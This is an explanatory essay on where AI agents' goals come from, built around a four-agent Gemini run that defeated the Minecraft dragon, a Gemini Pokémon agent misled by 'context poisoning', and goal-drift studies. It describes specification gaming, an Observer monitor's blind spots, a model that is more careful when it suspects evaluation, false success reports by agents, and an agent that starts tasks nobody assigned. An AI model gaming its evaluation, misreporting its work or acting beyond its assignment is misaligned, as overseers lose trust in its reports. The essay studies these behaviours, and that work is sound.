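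These agents wrote programs and read text, whereas SIMA 2 looks at the screen and presses keys. A typical program told the character to walk to certain coordinates and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots, carried out the program and returned the character's position, health and inventory, or an error message. The agent read this and wrote the next program. No network had been trained on recordings of play to turn visual input into movements, so there was no obvious place for a shortcut like π0.5's memory of where the milk used to stand to form.

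One paragraph of instructions set the goal. It made defeating the dragon "the only criterion" and allowed any means "within the rules of survival mode", Minecraft's standard mode. As in every environment, the agents also had general instructions to verify the results of their actions, record lessons in a shared memory, report honestly, and pursue the objective instead of exploiting flaws in the environment or its evaluation.

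### From bare hands to the dragon

The agents started with nothing in a randomly generated world, on Easy difficulty. They had to make tools, collect ingredients in a dangerous region called the Nether, and use these to open a portal to the End, where the dragon lives. They defeated it after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. A character that dies loses time and possessions but returns to life elsewhere, so the game continues. Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026) attributes 351 of the deaths to monsters, 69 to the dragon, 67 to drowning, 57 to falls into the void and 47 to lava.

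Nobody assigned the agents roles. Ten minutes into the run, an agent called janesick proposed a division of labor in the game's chat, and within a minute another, auratian, proposed a different one. They soon agreed on roles, and Gyldenia looked for food and beds, bulicame dug for diamonds, janesick made iron tools, and auratian prepared the portal to the Nether.

All four agents had the same trained network and the same objective, so their subgoals must have differed because of the chat, each agent's own situation and chance. Unlike the shield-hoarding agent in the grid world, gyldenia stopped gathering supplies when the team needed something else, and later destroyed six of the ten crystals that protected the dragon.

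The fight in the End took nearly 14 hours. Crystals on tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health, but about eight hours passed before auratian pointed this out and found that an agent could pile up dirt beside a pillar, climb the dirt and punch the crystal. Guides to the game explain what the crystals do, so Gemini 4 Argon had probably read about them. A failure to use that knowledge when it was needed seems enough to explain the delay, without supposing that the agents had a different goal. Once they had the method, the agents destroyed all ten crystals in four hours and 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

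### Dying on purpose and seeing through rock

The dragon sometimes got stuck during the fight. The agents worked out that it would reset if they all left the End, because the game stops running a region with no players in it. The quickest way out was to die, so seventeen and a half hours into the run, all four jumped into the void within six minutes of each other.

In these jumps, making progress conflicted with staying alive. Staying alive usually helps a player make progress, so an agent could come to pursue survival for its own sake, as the agent in the keys-and-chests game came to pursue keys. An agent with that goal would not have jumped, so these agents treated their characters' survival as a means to progress. This is weak evidence about whether they would accept being shut down, since a character's death doesn't affect the agent that controls it.

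The jumps also relied on a quirk of the game, which raises the question of whether they were reward hacking. There was no reward in the strict sense, because the network didn't learn from the run, but the agents could still have met their criterion by a trick. Leaving the End to reset the dragon didn't meet the criterion, since the team still had to fight the dragon afterward, and human players use the same shortcut to leave. If the agents had instead found a spot from which they could safely shoot a stuck dragon, they would have avoided much of the fight, and people could reasonably disagree about whether this was within the rules. Writing a program that made the server announce a victory while the dragon was still alive would clearly be specification gaming.

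The agents' view of the world is harder to classify. Mineflayer gave them data on which blocks were nearby, including blocks behind solid rock. Many Minecraft servers ban people who use software to see ore through rock, but even an ordinary program to mine all the iron within 16 blocks benefits from this data. Mineflayer also exposed the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current behavior phase, and the agents inspected this state between attempts while they worked out rules for the fight.

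But the researchers had supplied this information through the library, and the objective didn't ask the agents to play as a person would, so using it to defeat the dragon was permitted. It would have been cheating if the task had been to show that an agent can play Minecraft under human conditions, and Faldor and colleagues list it among the limitations of their result. Whether the same program is legitimate or an exploit therefore depends on what the task's designers meant to ask for, and watching the agent more closely can't settle that.

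### A clean record from one run

A fifth agent, the Observer, followed the session without playing. It was told to check the players' claims against the record and to report any exploited flaws or fabricated results. It flagged no specification gaming, and the researchers found none in the sample of logs they reviewed.

This is better evidence than the published account of SIMA 2 offers, because someone checked whether the agents exploited flaws. It is still limited, partly because the agents had been told not to exploit flaws, so the result doesn't show what they would have done without that instruction. An instruction alone doesn't guarantee compliance. Golechha and colleagues' models learned to use exploits that their instructions forbade, but those models were rewarded for it in training, whereas the Minecraft agents were not trained during the run. The Minecraft agents also had few opportunities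 to exploit flaws, because the server's cheat commands were off and the programs could not start other processes or write files.

The Observer was another instance of the same coding agent, so it may make the same mistakes as the players, just as SIMA 2's reward model may make the same mistakes as SIMA 2. Researchers could measure how much the Observer misses by planting a few known exploits in a copy of the logs and checking which ones it reports.

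Human review doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but a sample can easily miss something rare. The paper doesn't give the size of the sample. As an invented example, suppose that five of the 2,783 programs exploited a flaw and that people read a random tenth of all programs. The chance that they would see none of the five is about

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

A single run also can't show how often such agents cheat. If one run in ten contained an exploit, a single run would still be clean 90% of the time, and it would take 29 runs for the chance of all of them being clean to fall below 5%. By the paper's estimate, this run cost about $810 at introductory list prices, including the Observer, so 29 runs would cost about $23,500.

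The agents may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. thezvi concludes from Google's safety report that Gemini 4 Argon is much more aware of being evaluated than earlier Gemini models, though it is unclear how much this affects its behavior. In one line quoted there, the model decides against hijacking a compiler because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The Minecraft agents' instructions included the location of the server's recording of the game, so they had reason to think someone might check.

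The players' written reasoning might show whether such thoughts played a part. It came to about four million tokens, roughly a quarter of their output. The paper lists programs, messages and game events among its records but doesn't mention a review of the reasoning. Even a full review could miss an exploit that the reasoning didn't mention, as happened in Google's run with a penalty on reasoning.

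### Two false reports

The agents made false statements during the run. One of auratian's programs falsely announced a success in the chat. Two minutes later, auratian withdrew the message and blamed "an unguarded script branch", a part of the program that sent the announcement without checking whether it was true. One second after burning to death, janesick reported that it was coming back with twelve blaze powder, an ingredient for the portal to the End. Gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

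Neither report looks like an attempt to deceive. The first was a programming error, and janesick's message may have been prepared before the death and sent after it. But a team that believes such a report will plan around ingredients it doesn't have. A mistaken warning might also have spread quickly and widely among these agents, as a useful one did. Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia warned the others about a problem with Mineflayer's crafting function, and all four agents later wrote programs containing a helper function with the fix, 655 in total.

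The agents had good ways to catch errors. The server kept an independent record, their instructions told them to verify results, and each agent could check a teammate's message against what it had seen. An agent that plays alone and relies on its own notes has fewer chances to notice a mistake.

### The tea that didn't exist

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on an earlier family of models, describes such an agent. Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, set up Gemini 2.5 Pro to play Pokémon Blue, a 1996 Game Boy game. The model had trouble reading the screen, so a program translated parts of the game's memory into text for it. When Zhang removed the images for a while, the agent did about as well.

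The surrounding program also managed the agent's memory, replacing the recent history with a summary every 100 turns and compressing the summaries further every 1,000 turns. The agent kept a written list of goals, with a primary, secondary and tertiary goal at the top. Every 25 turns, another instance of Gemini read the same material and criticized the agent's play.

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, he wants an item called Tea instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed up the versions and spent many hours looking for Tea, which doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue, or trying to give it to the guard.

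The agent was right that its final goal was to finish the game. But it formed a false belief from its knowledge of the remakes, and by planning sensibly from that belief, it set itself an impossible subgoal. Once a false statement is in the goal list or a summary, the agent reads it as an established fact at every later step. It then treats failing to find any Tea as a reason to search somewhere else. When the program clears the history, it may delete the evidence against the statement but keep the statement.

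*Gemini 2.5* calls the worst cases "context poisoning", where misinformation about the state of the game is in many parts of the agent's notes at once. A simple invented model shows why this is hard to undo. Suppose that each time the agent reviews its notes, it removes each copy of a false statement with a probability of one half, and that any copy it misses is later copied back to the other places. With *n* copies, the chance of removing them all in one review is

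$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n,$$

so the agent needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> reviews on average. A single copy takes two reviews, while copies in the goal list, the summary and the critic's comments take eight. With a review every 100 turns, that is the difference between 200 and 800 turns. The critic was no sure protection in practice, either. The report names it as one of the sources of the agent's fixations, which is another reason for caution about an Observer that runs on the same model as the players.

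Context poisoning also led to what the report calls the "black-out" strategy. The agent let all its Pokémon faint, which returned it to the nearest healing center but lost it half its money, when it could have walked out. Neither this nor the Minecraft agents' jumps into the void is evidence that an agent wants to lose, though the two look similar on video. The Pokémon agent was acting on false notes, while the Minecraft agents were acting on a correct understanding of how the dragon resets.

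For a second run, Zhang told the model to act as a player completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. The model avoided several of its earlier hallucinations, though it may also have lost some useful knowledge. It finished in 406.5 hours, compared with 813 for the first run. The instruction can't explain all of this improvement, because the second run also used a newer version of the model and a finished version of the program around it. Zhang was still changing that program during the first run, and The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* reports that he sometimes intervened, for example to limit the agent's use of escape items.

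On its own, the search for Tea could look like goal misgeneralization. One way to test this would be to delete every mention of Tea from the notes and add that the guard accepts a drink from the vending machine. The agent would buy the drink if it wanted to pass the guard, but would keep looking for Tea if it had learned to want Tea itself.

### Prompt, notes, weights or program

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that language agents like these largely avoid goal misgeneralization. They define a language agent as one that repeatedly calls a language model and keeps its goals, beliefs and plans in files as ordinary sentences. The agents that hoarded shields and keys treated a means as an end, but a language agent can be told which is the means and which is the end. The Minecraft run supports this, since the agents gave up their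 characters' lives when that served the objective.

The Pokémon run exposes a weakness in the argument by showing that a readable plan can still send the agent after something impossible, although readability does help people find the mistake. Also, a sentence in a file becomes a goal only if the surrounding program shows it to the model and the model acts on it. If a program put the word "avoid" in front of every stored goal, the same file would produce the opposite behavior.

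A prompt can give an agent a goal that nobody intended. In *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of power-seeking on computer systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw a list of upcoming tasks in its instructions and treated it as permission to work through them. After finishing its assigned task, it started the next one unasked, guessing the objective from a name such as "analyze-access-logs". A model that judged the transcripts flagged some of Gemini's behavior as power-seeking, but the researchers later attributed that behavior to hallucination or a lack of ability.

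An agent's goal can thus depend on the prompt, its notes, the trained weights and the surrounding program. In the Minecraft run, all four pointed toward the dragon. The prompt named it, and the notes were full of plans for reaching it. The model had also presumably read many texts in which players "beat" Minecraft by killing the dragon, so it might have pursued it without being told to. As with the red house at the end of the street, we can't tell from success which source was guiding the agents.

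The surrounding program can also supply part of an agent's strategy. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* mentions that Claude Opus 5 had killed the dragon earlier, using 37 ready-made, high-level tools. The people who chose those tools had already decided part of what was worth doing. Faldor and colleagues gave their agents no such tools, so less of the strategy can have come from the program.

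To separate the sources, researchers have to change one while holding the others constant. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated stock trading. It studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its instructed goal over time. *Technical Report* (2025) had found goal drift in every agent it evaluated on long tasks with pressure toward another goal. In the 2026 study, the researchers instructed models to maximize profit, then sent them simulated messages in favor of investing in companies with low emissions. Nearly all the models kept pursuing profit for 30 steps.

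The researchers then had the models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model that had already drifted. Only the history changed, while the prompt and each model's weights stayed the same. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning now drifted too, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept pursuing profit.

Menon and colleagues also ran the reverse test, letting a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changing the prompt to ask for low emissions while leaving the history in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. For some models, then, a record of past behavior outweighs the current instructions. The models tested were from 2024 and 2025 and the tasks were much shorter, so Gemini 4 Argon may be more robust.

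Similar experiments would be possible in Minecraft.

| Possible source of the goal | What to change | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Halfway through, tell the agents to leave the dragon alive | They stop attacking, despite their notes |
| Notes | Add a false note that they first need an item that doesn't exist | They look for it, and stop when the note is deleted |
| Trained weights | Start without any objective, then repeat with another model | They head for the dragon anyway, or the two models pursue different things |
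| Surrounding program | Change only what it keeps when it shortens the history | Their goal changes after the history has been shortened |

In another of Menon and colleagues' tests, many models recognized that their goal had changed back to profit and invested new money accordingly, but they kept the low-emission stocks they already held, so their portfolios still reflected the earlier goal.

The Minecraft run may already have produced some relevant evidence. The session continued for about a day after the dragon's death, and the agents ran another 56 programs. They had already met their only criterion, so something else must have guided what they chose to do. The paper doesn't describe what they did during that time.
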